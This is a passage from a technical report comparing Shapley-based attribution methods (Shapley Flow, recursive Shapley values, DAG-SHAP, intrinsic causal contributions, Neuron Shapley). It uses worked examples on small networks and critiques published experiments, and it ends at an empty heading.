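Every row adds up to 4. With the cut right before the model, the season gets no credit because the model doesn't use it. Marginal Shapley values give the same result. With the cut right after the season, the season gets all 4 points, as it does under the asymmetric method of Frye and colleagues. Wang and colleagues think either answer can mislead on its own. Changing the season would change the slipperiness, and so would turning off the sprinkler.

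Shapley Flow also uses the cuts to reinterpret the dispute between marginal and conditional Shapley values. It argues that each approach is faithful to some model, and that the two differ in how much of the graph they count as part of that model.

The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues give credit to both the season and the features downstream of it, but these features must all share the same 4 points. Wang and colleagues object that a feature then loses credit merely because the graph also includes something it affects. Assigning credit to arrows avoids this, because the credit on one arrow doesn't reduce the credit on the next. The same 7 points that enter the sprinkler leave it as 5 and 2. A node's score is the sum of the credit on its outgoing arrows.

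### Messages and histories

An explanation boundary is a pair (D, F) that splits the graph's nodes into two sets. D is the data side and contains every node with no incoming edges. F is the model side and contains the output. No edge may run from F to D. The edges from D to F form the cut set, and the analyst treats everything in F as a single black box.

Shapley Flow then treats each edge as a message channel. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, explain the mechanism in terms of memory slots. Each node has one slot per parent, which initially holds that parent's reference value. When an edge transmits, the parent's current value overwrites the slot, and the receiving node recomputes its own value from all its slots. If only some of a parent's edges have transmitted, its children can hold different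 values for it at the same time.

A history is a list of edges in the order they transmit. The order matters because an edge carries whatever value its source has at that moment. If the edge from h1 to the output in the four-unit network transmits before h1 has received anything, the output still has the old value and the edge must transmit again later. The value function v therefore takes an ordered list of edges, whereas an ordinary Shapley calculation takes only the set of players that are on. A message that crosses the boundary into F goes straight through to the output.

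### The axioms

Shapley Flow keeps three of Shapley's axioms in modified form and adds one of its own. Here, x is the explained case, x′ is the reference case, and φ(e) is the credit of edge e.

- Efficiency: on every boundary, the credits of the edges in the cut set add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity and null player: as for ordinary Shapley values, but with edges as the players.
- Boundary consistency: if an edge lies in the cut sets of two boundaries, it gets the same credit on both.

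$$\sum_{e\in \mathrm{cut}(D,F)}\phi(e)=f(x)-f(x'),\qquad \phi_{B_1}(e)=\phi_{B_2}(e)\ \text{ for } e\in\mathrm{cut}(B_1)\cap\mathrm{cut}(B_2)$$

Wang and colleagues justify boundary consistency by arguing that, without it, an analyst could change the upstream credit by adding detail about a model to the graph, even though the model hadn't changed.

Together with efficiency, the axiom implies that credit is conserved as it flows through the graph. For any node with incoming and outgoing edges, a cut just before the node and a cut just after it differ only in that the first contains the node's incoming edges and the second its outgoing ones. All the other edges have the same credit on both cuts, and both cuts have the same total, so the credit entering the node must equal the credit leaving it.

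Wang and colleagues prove that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Their proof uses simple games in which v is 1 for any history that begins with a particular list of edges and 0 for all others. In such a game only the last edge on the list can change v, so the other edges get zero and efficiency determines what the last one gets. Every other value function is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its credits too. Shapley's symmetry axiom isn't needed, because the choice of histories takes its place. The rule is unique only given these axioms. Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, derive a different rule, the recursive Shapley value, from their own flow-based axioms.

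### The depth-first algorithm

The rule that satisfies the axioms comes from a depth-first search, which follows one path all the way to the output before it tries another:

1. Add a single source node with an edge to every node that has no parents, and fill all memory slots with reference values.
2. Choose an order for the outgoing edges of each node.
3. Starting at the source, transmit along the first edge, recompute the node at the other end, and continue along that node's first edge until the output recomputes.
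4. Note how much the output changed, and credit this amount to every edge on the path just followed.
5. Go back to the most recent node that still has an unused outgoing edge, and follow that edge in the same way. If a path reaches a node for a second time, the node recomputes and transmits along all its outgoing edges again.
6. Repeat this for every possible choice of orders in step 2, and average the credits.

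The credit of a path p, and from it the credit of an edge, is

$$\tilde\phi(p)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\big[\tilde v(\text{paths up to and including }p)-\tilde v(\text{paths before }p)\big],\qquad \phi(e)=\sum_{p\ni e}\tilde\phi(p)$$

where Π is the set of path orders that a depth-first search can produce, and ṽ is the output after the network has followed the listed paths in that order.

Depth-first search guarantees boundary consistency because once a message reaches a node, all the node's outgoing edges transmit before anything else happens upstream. The effect on the output, measured from upstream, is therefore the same whether the node is inside or outside the black box.

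This resembles the Owen value's rule that the members of a group must join consecutively. If the graph is a tree, the credits on the edges into its leaves are Owen values, with groups defined by the tree. The upstream wiring can therefore determine how credit is divided downstream. Suppose a majority unit has inputs a, b and c, where a and b copy one upstream node and c copies another. Then c gets zero credit, just as it did when an analyst grouped a and b by hand. Here the grouping at least reflects a real dependence, because a and b always agree.

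The search takes a lot of computation in deep networks because each run has to follow every path. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths from each input to an output. Sampling some of the orders reduces the number of runs but doesn't shorten each run. Wang and colleagues worked with small graphs and left complex ones as an open question.

### Tests on assumed graphs

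Wang and colleagues first tested the method on linear models, where the right answers are known. The direct effect of a feature is its weight times its change from the reference value. What they call its indirect effect is the change in the output when someone intervenes on the feature and lets everything downstream respond. One dataset came from random graphs of ten nodes. Another came from a US nutrition survey, with 18 measurements for each of 9,932 people. The table shows the average absolute error over 1,000 test cases:

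| Method | Direct, survey | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, survey | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last row confirm that Shapley Flow separates direct from indirect effects, which a method that gives each feature a single number can't do. But the test is easy because the model is linear. Players in a linear model have no joint effects, so every order gives the same credits and a single run is enough. Any reasonable way of sharing joint effects would pass, including methods that would give very different credits from one another on a non-linear network.

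The paper's non-linear test used a tree-based model trained to predict survival from the same survey. Each attribution method explained the model's prediction for a 40-year-old by comparison with a 35-year-old. Positive credit means a higher predicted risk of death. Age's credit was 0.1 with marginal Shapley values, −0.26 with conditional ones and 0.16 with the asymmetric method.

The 0.1 covers only the model's direct use of age. The 0.16 also includes age's effect through other features, especially blood pressure. The negative score arises in orders where serum magnesium comes before age. People with this person's magnesium level are older than 40 on average, so revealing the true age lowers the expected age and therefore the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues call this result misleading, which seems right because older people in the survey did tend to die earlier. Shapley Flow used separate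 edges to show age's direct effect and its effect through blood pressure.

These results rest on a causal graph that Wang and colleagues drew themselves and describe as an oversimplification for illustration. They put age, race and sex at the top, followed by a poverty index and then the laboratory measurements. They also added some nodes that aren't in the data, such as "blood protein", which changed the results. Marginal values gave −0.09 to serum protein, but the asymmetric method gave it nothing and put −0.08 on the blood protein node. Without that node, the credit would have had to go somewhere else.

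Later users have also had to supply their own graphs. In *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025), Schreyer, Tausendfreund and colleagues used domain knowledge to draw one for the French electricity market, then estimated Shapley Flow credits from 750 sampled orders and 96 reference cases. The gas price had the largest direct effect on electricity prices. River flow acted through two routes, hydropower and the cooling of nuclear plants, and both effects were strongly non-linear. When effects are non-linear, the credit on one route can depend on which other routes the analyst has drawn.

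### The four-unit network

The four-unit network, with h1 = OR(x1, x2), h2 = x2 and y = AND(h1, h2), needs no assumed causal graph. The scores below for this network and its redrawn versions are this report's own calculations, not results from Wang and colleagues.

Three paths lead from the inputs to the output: x1 through h1, x2 through h1, and x2 through h2. A depth-first search can follow them in four orders:

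| First path | Second path | Third path | Path that turns the output on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 via h1 | x2 via h1 | x2 via h2 | x2 via h2 |
| x1 via h1 | x2 via h2 | x2 via h1 | x2 via h2 |
| x2 via h1 | x2 via h2 | x1 via h1 | x2 via h2 |
| x2 via h2 | x2 via h1 | x1 via h1 | x2 via h1 |

So x1 gets 0, x2 gets 1, h1 gets 1/4 and h2 gets 3/4. The inputs get the same scores as when they were the only players.

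The search leaves out the two orders in which the path from x1 comes between the two paths from x2. In one of them, x2 turns on h2, and x1 then turns on h1 before x2 has transmitted to h1, so the output comes on because of x1. If all six orders counted equally, the edge from x1 to h1 would therefore get 1/6 on the cut just after both inputs. On a cut that leaves x2 inside the black box, the same edge would get 0, because x2 then turns on both hidden units together or neither. Wang and colleagues use an abstract game to make the same point, that averaging over all histories can break boundary consistency.

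Shapley Flow gives h1 a score of 1/4 and h2 a score of 3/4, whereas each got 1/2 when the hidden units were the only players. The black box is the final AND in both calculations, but Shapley Flow also takes account of what lies upstream of the cut. Half of its runs begin with x1, which turns on h1, so h2 gets all the credit when x2 arrives. In the other half, h1 and h2 are equally likely to complete the AND, so h2 gets 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 overall. If the analyst leaves x1 out of the graph and holds it at 0, the hidden units get 1/2 each again. Including x1 therefore moves a quarter of the total credit from h1 to h2, even though x1 gets none itself. The analyst must specify how much of the graph before the boundary to include, as well as where the boundary lies.

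### Redrawing one wire

We can now replace the edge from x2 to h1 with two new units, c1 and c2, that each copy x2 and feed into h1, which becomes OR(x1, c1, c2). The output and all the original units keep the same values on every input, so one could reasonably call this the same computation with a duplicated connection.

There are now twelve runs, two orders for the inputs times six orders for the three edges that leave x2. In the six runs that begin with x1, h2 still gets all the credit. In the other six, h1 gets the credit only if the edge to h2 comes first among the three, which happens in two runs. So h1 gets 2/12 = 1/6 and h2 gets 5/6, while x1 stays at 0 and x2 at 1.

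The edge from x2 to h2 has gone from 3/4 to 5/6, even though nobody touched it. Other ways of drawing the connection between x2 and h1 give other results:

| How x2 connects to h1 | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct edge | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| One copy of x2 in between | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Two parallel copies, either of which is enough | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Two parallel copies, both needed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One copy of x2, which then feeds two further copies | 1/4 | 3/4 |

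In every row, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. The third and last rows differ only in where the wire forks. In the third row, it forks at x2, so x2 has three outgoing edges and the search gives more of its orders to the h1 side. In the last row, it forks one step later, so an analyst can cut the graph at the two edges that leave x2, with the fork entirely inside the black box. Boundary consistency keeps the credit on those two edges fixed, so the scores of h1 and h2 don't change.

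The credit can move a long way. Suppose that k parallel copies lead from x2 to h1 and m parallel copies lead from x2 to h2, and that one copy is enough to turn on either unit. In runs that begin with x2, h1 gets the credit if the first of these edges leads to h2, which happens in a fraction m/(k + m) of the orders. So

$$\phi(h_1)=\frac{m}{2(k+m)},\qquad \phi(h_2)=1-\frac{m}{2(k+m)}$$

By adding wires that change nothing about the output, an analyst can move h1's credit arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1/2.

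Extra copies don't always reduce a player's credit, though. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, under the Shapley value, a player who splits into two copies never receives less in total if the game is submodular. In a submodular game, a player never adds more to a coalition than to a smaller coalition inside it. An OR of two players is submodular, and duplicating one of them raises its total credit from 1/2 to 2/3. The same change lowers the total from 1/2 to 1/3 in an AND, which isn't submodular, if either copy can stand in for the original. The four-unit network ends in an AND, which is why h1 loses credit when its wire is doubled.

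This kind of redrawing happens in practice when an analyst of GPT-2 small counts the messages into a head's queries, keys and values separately, which turns one edge into three. The three edges aren't exact copies, since the head uses them differently, but they give the search more orders to average over, much as exact copies would.

### Implementation invariance and refinement

Wang and colleagues list implementation invariance among the benefits of their method and say that it follows directly from boundary consistency. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of this property, which requires two models to get identical attributions if their outputs agree on all inputs. Wang and colleagues explain it more narrowly, saying that knowing the computational graph of f doesn't change the attribution upstream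 of f.

The gloss holds in all the examples above: x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1 however an analyst draws the inside of the four-unit network. But the property doesn't extend to edges inside the redrawn part, or to other edges that leave the same node. The axiom compares two cuts through one graph, and doubling the wire creates a second graph. Each drawing separately satisfies boundary consistency. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know which hidden units deserve the credit, though it isn't a problem for someone who wants to explain a prediction by its inputs.

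In an appendix, Janzing and colleagues describe boundary consistency more broadly, as the formal version of Wang and colleagues' requirement that any measure of an edge's influence be invariant to "refinement" of the causal model. This description is accurate for edges that lead into a black box if refinement only reveals what happens inside the box. But if doubling a wire also counts as refinement, the formal axiom is weaker than the description, because doubling the wire changes the score of the edge from x2 to h2.

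Janzing and colleagues' own measure, intrinsic causal contribution, passes a version of this test. In their introductory example, train B waits for a late train A, and train C then waits for B. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the delay that B adds to what it inherited from A. To calculate intrinsic contributions, they give each node its own noise term, which stands for whatever the node's parents don't determine, and rewrite the final outcome as a function of all the noise terms. The noise terms then become the players in a Shapley calculation, where v measures how much knowing them reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

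Janzing and colleagues argue that a physicist should always be able to refine the description of a chain by inserting an exact copy of a node, because one can inspect a signal just after it leaves its source. The copy has no noise of its own, so its contribution is zero and the other contributions stay the same. Their proof covers any added node whose noise is irrelevant to the outcome, so it should also cover two parallel copies.

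Despite this stability, the measure is of little use inside a trained network. With fixed weights and no randomness in the forward pass, every hidden unit is an exact function of the inputs, so by this definition its intrinsic contribution is zero, however the units are wired.

The measure also changes when the analyst leaves nodes out of the graph. If Y copies X and passes the value on to Z, Y gets no credit when X is included, but it gets X's credit when X is left out. Janzing and colleagues accept this as part of what "intrinsic" means. They compare it to crediting a whole document to someone who wrote only one section, because nobody mentioned the earlier authors.

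They also consider a chain from X to Y to Z in which each node has its own noise. Leaving out Y can change the contribution of X to Z because, they explain, Shapley values average over combinations of background conditions, and there are fewer combinations without Y. The merging rule from the four-unit network gives the size of the change. Without Y, the noise terms of Y and Z act as a single player, so X gains one sixth of the three noise terms' joint dividend.

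## Do hidden units earn credit of their own? Recursive Shapley values and DAG-SHAP

In the four-unit network, Shapley Flow gives the hidden units scores of 1/4 and 3/4 for the credit that passes through them, while the intrinsic contribution of Janzing and colleagues gives them zero because they add nothing of their own. Two other rules for crediting edges differ in the same way. The recursive Shapley value of Singal and colleagues passes credit down from the sources, much as Shapley Flow does. DAG-SHAP, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to credit each node only for its own part.

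### The recursive Shapley value

Singal and colleagues illustrate their rule on a linear graph with two sources, X1 and X2, which both change from 0 to 1:

$$X_3=5X_1,\qquad X_4=X_5=X_2,\qquad Y=X_1+X_3+2X_4+2X_5$$

The output Y rises from 0 to 10, and the calculation divides this change from the top down:

1. Add a dummy node with an edge to each source, and treat these two edges as the players of a Shapley game while all other edges transmit normally. X1 adds 6 and X2 adds 4 in either order, so they get 6 and 4.
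2. At X1, the players are its two outgoing edges. X1 would have received only 1 if just the edge to Y had carried its change, and 5 if just the edge to X3 had. The edges get 1 and 5.
3. At X2, the edges to X4 and X5 get 2 each in the same way.
4. X3, X4 and X5 have one outgoing edge each, which carries everything the node received.

The change of 10 therefore reaches Y as 1, 5, 2 and 2. In general, each node j has a game of its own:

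$$v_j(S)=\text{credit that } j \text{ would receive if only the edges in } S \text{ carried its change},\qquad \pi_{jk}=\phi_{(j,k)}(v_j)$$

Here S is a set of edges leaving j, and π is the credit on the edge from j to k. The rule is recursive because computing v_j requires replaying the games further up with some of j's edges switched off. A switched-off edge transmits its source's reference value.

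Singal and colleagues prove that only this rule satisfies four axioms: conservation of credit, which Shapley Flow also satisfies, and Shapley's null-player, symmetry and linearity axioms, applied to each node's own game. Symmetry, for example, means that two edges leaving the same node get equal credit if they always make the same difference to that node's credit.

Linear graphs are a weak test of the rule. Singal and Michailidis (2024) note in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* that most older methods give the same answer on them, the product of the weights along each path. Their non-linear example has X2 = X1 and Y = X1·X2, with X1 going from 0 to 1. Judea Pearl's natural direct effect changes X1 in the product and holds X2 at its old value, and his natural indirect effect does the reverse. Both are 0, so together they explain none of the change in Y. The same problem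 arises when an experimenter tests the inputs of an AND gate one at a time. The recursive value also counts the effect of each route when the other is already on, so each route gets 1/2.

If a graph has no intermediate nodes, the calculation ends after the first step and gives ordinary Shapley values, which depend on the reference. In an example from Singal and Michailidis, candidate 1 beats candidate 2 by two votes to one. If all three voters are undecided at the reference, candidate 1's two supporters get 2/3 each and the third voter gets −1/3. If the third voter already supports candidate 2 at the reference, the two supporters get 1/2 each and the third voter gets 0.

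### Where it departs from Shapley Flow

Shapley Flow also gives 1/2 to each route when Y = X1·X2. On the four-unit network, the recursive value and Shapley Flow both give 0 to x1, 1 to x2, 1/4 to h1 and 3/4 to h2. They are also equally sensitive to redrawing the network. Replacing the wire from x2 to h1 with two parallel copies raises h2's score from 3/4 to 5/6 under both rules.

The rules can give different results when a node takes several values on the way from its reference value to its actual one. One made-up example is a graph with X3 = X1 + X2, X4 = X3 and Y = X3²·X4. When both sources, X1 and X2, go from 0 to 1, X3 goes from 0 to 2 and Y from 0 to 8. All 8 points of credit pass through X3, which has one edge to Y and another to X4.

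Under the recursive value, an edge that is off carries 0. If either edge is off, Y stays at 0 whatever values the sources take, so X3 receives no credit. The two edges therefore make the same difference to X3's credit, and flow symmetry gives them 4 each.

Shapley Flow changes the sources one at a time, so X3 first becomes 1 and later 2. In the table, the first number in each sum is what the edge earns after the first source changes, and the second is what it earns after the second source changes:

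| Edge that transmits first | X3→Y | X3→X4 |
|---|---|---|
| X3→Y | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| X3→X4 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The difference comes from Shapley Flow's memory slots, which let Y combine the latest value of X3 with an X4 computed from X3's previous value. In the recursive calculation, an edge carries either the reference value or the current one. Wang and colleagues don't require flow symmetry, so credits of 5 and 3 break none of their axioms, and we can't use the uniqueness proofs to choose between the two rules. The choice could matter a lot in a real network, where hidden units usually have many inputs and take many intermediate values.

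### Edge interventions

Sun and colleagues object that both flow methods let only nodes without parents introduce anything new, and treat every other node as only passing on what it inherited. In their running example, a model uses two features, X1 and X2, where X2 is X1 plus its own noise, N2. The explained input is (0.2, 0.8), so X2 inherits 0.2 from X1 and the other 0.6 comes from N2.

An edge intervention sets the value passed along one edge to the parent's actual value and leaves the parent's other edges unchanged. DAG-SHAP intervenes on the edges one at a time and averages each edge's effect on the expected prediction over all permitted orders. An order is permitted if the edges into each node come before the edges out of it. Here the edge from X1 to X2 must precede the edge from X2 to the model, which leaves three orders. As in Shapley Flow, a feature's score is the total credit on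 its outgoing edges.

This ordering rule separates a feature's own contribution from what it inherits. When the edge from X2 to the model comes on, X2 has already received 0.2 from X1, so the edge gets credit only for the difference between 0.8 and X2's expected value given that X1 is 0.2.

Sun and colleagues leave the model unspecified. Suppose it adds the two features, and that X1 and N2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average prediction is then 1.5 and the explained one is 1.0, so the credits should divide −0.5:

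| Method | X1 | X2 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | −0.3 | −0.2 | – |
| Flow methods, with N2 drawn as a source | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| DAG-SHAP | −0.6 | +0.1 | – |

X2 is below its average of 1 only because X1 is low. Its own part, 0.6, is 0.1 above average, and DAG-SHAP credits X2 with exactly that amount. The flow methods give the same 0.1 once the analyst draws the noise as a separate source. So the objection holds for graphs that leave the noise out, but is easy to fix in this example. Putting noise in the equations isn't enough, though. Singal and Michailidis do this, but the noise gets no credit because they use the same noise before and after the change and average over it.

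Sun and colleagues also object that the flow methods' feature scores don't add up to the total change. In the table, −0.6 and −0.2 sum to −0.8 because the part of X1's effect that passes through X2 counts at both nodes. The credits on any single cut still add up to the total change of −0.5.

### Externality and exogeneity

Sun and colleagues use "exogeneity" to mean that a feature gets credit only for influence that originates with it, and "externality" to mean that its credit also includes what it gains by cooperating with its descendants. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric method lacks externality because a cause always joins the coalition before its effects.

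They illustrate this with X2 = X1·N2 and Y = X1·X2, with all explained values equal to 1. X1 starts at 0, and N2 is random between 0 and 1 until X2's outgoing edge is switched on. The asymmetric method switches on X1 first, which raises the expected output to 1/2, and X2 adds the other 1/2. DAG-SHAP includes an order in which X1's direct edge to Y is switched on last and adds the full 1. Averaged over its three orders, X1 gets 2/3 and X2 gets 1/3.

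Another of their examples is less convincing. In it, X2 = X1 + N2, Y is the larger of X1 and X2, and the explained input is (1, 2). They report 3/2 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, and argue that X1 deserves more because it also acts through X2. But they set the output to 0 when no edge is on, although the average output is 1, and then average over the noise for the other coalitions. Starting from the average, as their definition of DAG-SHAP requires, gives each feature 1/2. Setting both X1 and N2 to 0 at the reference also gives a tie, with 1 each. A tie makes sense because the output equals X1 + N2 in every real case and both terms are at their maximum.

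### The experiments

In the main synthetic test, X1 and X2 are uniform between 0 and 10, X3 and X4 each equal X1 + X2 plus their own noise, and the target is X1·X3 + X2·X4. Sun and colleagues also used census data on incomes above $50,000 and a wage dataset with IQ, education and years in the current job. They trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model on each dataset and sampled 200 orders for each explained case. The table gives the mean absolute distance from their benchmark:

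| Data and model | DAG-SHAP | Closest rival | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neural network | 6.84 | 19.80 (marginal) | 78.92 |
| Synthetic, trees | 4.21 | 21.30 (marginal) | 94.09 |
| Census, neural network | 0.12 | 0.21 (causal) | 0.63 |
| Census, trees | 0.40 | 0.52 (causal) | 2.11 |
| Wages, neural network | 0.08 | 0.27 (marginal) | 1.76 |
| Wages, trees | 0.05 | 0.41 (causal) | 0.95 |

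The benchmark behind these margins favors DAG-SHAP by construction. Sun and colleagues built it by splitting each feature into copies with one outgoing edge each, scoring the copies with the asymmetric causal method, and adding up the scores. Ordering the copies is equivalent to ordering the original edges, so an exact calculation of DAG-SHAP would match the benchmark by definition. DAG-SHAP's remaining error comes from estimation. The experiments measure how far other methods are from DAG-SHAP, and that distance isn't evidence that DAG-SHAP is right.

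They also don't test the objection to flow methods. Sun and colleagues left out Shapley Flow and the recursive value, reasoning that every feature in these datasets has its own exogenous contribution.

### A hidden unit has nothing exogenous to credit

Exogenous contributions are plausible for features such as education, which depends on much more than a person's age and race. But in an ordinary forward pass, a hidden unit is a fixed function of its inputs. The following argument is based on the definitions, not on a published result about networks.

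DAG-SHAP switches on every edge into a hidden unit before any edge out of it. By then the unit has received its parents' actual values and computed its own, so fixing an outgoing edge to that value changes nothing, in any permitted order. When DAG-SHAP is applied to a network, every hidden unit therefore gets exactly zero credit, whatever its weights and however much damage ablating it would do. The flow methods also give hidden units no credit of their own.

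The intrinsic contribution measure of Janzing and colleagues also gives hidden units zero credit. They connect it to an experiment they call a structure-preserving intervention, which keeps a node's parents as they are, draws new noise for the node and recomputes it. A hidden unit has no noise to redraw, so recomputing it gives the same value again.

The table below gives the scores for the four-unit network when both inputs go from 0 to 1. In the last row, each input is instead set to 0 or 1 independently at random, and the scores are shares of the output's variance.

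| Method | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Flow and recursive value | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Intrinsic contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DAG-SHAP gives 1/5 to x1, which never affects the output on any real input. In four of the 20 permitted orders of the network's five edges, x2 reaches h2 first, and x1 then reaches h1 before x2 does, so x1 turns the output on. Shapley Flow's depth-first search rules out this interleaving. The two edges leaving the hidden units get no credit, but if the orders left them out, x1 would get 1/6.

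DAG-SHAP is also hard to use on networks because its published sampling procedure draws random orders of all the edges and discards the invalid ones. In a chain of ten edges, only one order in about 3.6 million is valid, so an analyst would need a method that generates valid orders directly.

A hidden unit can score zero and still be important. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, three authors in turn each add one section to a document. The last author could have altered all three sections, so an ordinary intervention shows that author having the most influence. Janzing and colleagues regard both kinds of influence, what an author adds and what an author could change, as valid. A hidden unit is like an author who adds no text but could rewrite everything, and ablation measures the second kind of influence.

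### When the objection returns

Some networks do contain noise. Dropout switches off units at random during training, so an affected unit's parents don't fully determine its value. When a language model generates text by sampling, the choice of each token is random too.

An experimenter can also supply the exogenous part by overwriting a unit. In the four-unit network, let x1 be 1 and x2 be 0, so that h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. If the experimenter then sets h2 to 1, the output turns on, but nothing upstream explains h2's value. A flow graph can account for this change only if it includes a source for the overwrite. Both flow methods then give 1/2 to x1 and 1/2 to the overwrite, since the output needs both.

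DAG-SHAP gives 1/5 to x1 and 4/5 to h2. The edge leaving h2 must come after the edge entering h2 in every ordering, even though the entering edge carries no change. The leaving edge therefore usually comes after x1's edge too and completes the AND. h2 now has a contribution of its own, and DAG-SHAP credits it, but the amount of credit still depends on the connections around h2.

Cutting the graph above the hidden units has a similar effect. If the analyst leaves out x1 and x2, h1 and h2 become sources, and Shapley Flow, the recursive value and DAG-SHAP all give them 1/2 each. Singal and Michailidis assume that the sources vary independently, and Janzing and colleagues assume the same of the noise terms. Neither assumption holds for h1 and h2, since x2 turns on both. The cut graph can show how the final AND uses the activations it receives, but not what the hidden layer added, because the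 credit of 1/2 includes everything that h1 and h2 inherited from x2.

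## Image-network filters and attention flow: one layer of players or all layers

When an analyst cuts the four-unit network above its hidden units, the players h1 and h2 are in the same layer. In a network with many layers, the analyst can score one layer at a time or include units from every layer in one game. Both approaches have been published, and their scores are on different scales.

### Units in series

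In a chain of L units, one per layer, the output is 1 only if every unit is on. If all the units are players, the full set has the only nonzero dividend, which is 1, and each unit gets 1/L. If the analyst scores one layer at a time and leaves the rest of the network running, each unit gets 1. A unit in a chain of ten can therefore score 0.1 or 1, and adding a layer to the player set lowers the scores of the units already in it.

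Pooling the layers also changes how units compare with one another. Suppose a unit h comes before two units, a and b, in the next layer. In one network, the output needs h and at least one of a and b. In another, it needs all three.

| What the output needs | Players | h | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, and either a or b | one layer at a time | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| h, and either a or b | all three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
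| h, a and b | one layer at a time | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| h, a and b | all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Scoring one layer at a time gives the same numbers for both networks. In the pooled game, h gets four times as much credit as a in the first network and the same credit as a in the second, so the pooled scores distinguish a backup from a necessary partner. However, every pooled score also depends on how many layers the analyst includes.

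### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) put every layer into one game. They objected to treating one layer as if it were the input, because this ignores how its neurons interact with neurons in other layers. Earlier multi-perturbation lesion studies had scored much smaller networks in a similar way.

Ghorbani and Zou's main network was Inception-v3, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The players were its 17,216 filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position of an image, producing a map of activations. The value v(S) was the network's accuracy with only the filters in S on. Filters outside S always output their mean over a set of validation images, which blocked their information but kept the average signal to the next layer. Ghorbani and Zou didn't retrain the network after removing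 filters.

They write that the scores add up to the full network's accuracy. This is nearly true for the network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, because it gets almost nothing right with every filter off. It isn't true for their other network, a SqueezeNet that classifies faces as male or female. With every filter off, the SqueezeNet always gives the same answer and still gets 40% or 60% of the test faces right, depending on which answer it gives, so the scores add up only to its accuracy above that level.

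Nobody can evaluate 2 to the power of 17,216 coalitions, so they estimated the scores:

1. Draw a random order and remove the filters one at a time. After each removal, measure accuracy on a batch of 128 images and note the drop.
2. When accuracy falls below a threshold, treat the network as dead. All the filters left in that order get zero for this run.
3. Keep an average drop and a confidence interval for each filter. In later runs, measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest score.
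4. Stop when the top 100 filters are clearly separated from the rest.

The last two steps form a multi-armed bandit method, which allocates a limited number of trials where they are most useful. On SqueezeNet it needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines.

The second step shows that only coalitions with about 90% or more of the filters matter much in this game, since removing about 10% of filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3. The Shapley formula weights every coalition size equally, but at roughly nine-tenths of those sizes the network is already broken and no filter makes much difference. A filter's score is therefore close to one-tenth of its average effect on a lightly damaged network. The threshold is unclear, since one appendix of the paper gives it as 20% accuracy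 and another as 10%. With a 20% threshold, the estimator would leave up to about a quarter of the total credit unassigned.

### What the removal test supports

Ghorbani and Zou then removed the filters with the highest scores and measured accuracy on images they hadn't used for scoring. Accuracy fell from 74% to 38% without the top 10 filters, to 8% without the top 20, and to chance without the top 30. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

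These drops are measurements of v for a few particular coalitions, so they don't depend on the Shapley formula and would be the same if someone had found the 20 filters by guessing. They do depend on the reference value and on the choice to remove whole filters. They also don't show that the other 17,000 filters are dispensable, because removing a random tenth of the filters destroys the network too.

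Other findings depend on the pooled ranking. More of the top 100 filters were in the early layers, which Ghorbani and Zou connect with the idea that early layers learn general features. They may be right, but counting the top filters in each layer means comparing scores across layers, and the small networks above show that such comparisons change when the layers are not pooled. The size of each score also depends on pooling.

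Treating a filter as one player merges its activations at every position, so removing the filter switches them all off together. An early filter usually merges more positions than a late one because the network shrinks the image as it goes. By the merging rule, this can raise or lower the filter's credit, depending on how the positions interact. The removal test doesn't show whether a critical filter matters everywhere in the image or only in a few places.

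In one experiment, they trained a second SqueezeNet with half of its filters switched off at random during training, which encourages redundancy. The scores moved closer to zero, and the network kept working after losing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still ruined it. Here the credit changed because the computation had changed, and the results of the removal tests changed too.

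The choice of value function v can also change how filters rank. When v measured an attacker's success at fooling Inception-v3 with slightly altered images, the filters' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their scores when v measured accuracy. Removing the top 16 filters in the attack ranking cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou note that an attacker who knew about the removal could design a new attack.

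They also used the scores to repair a SqueezeNet model that was much less accurate on Black women's faces than on others. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on a balanced set of faces, then removed the filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and the average over all four groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. An engineer can check and use this repair without accepting that Shapley values divide credit fairly.

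### The same scores in 2026

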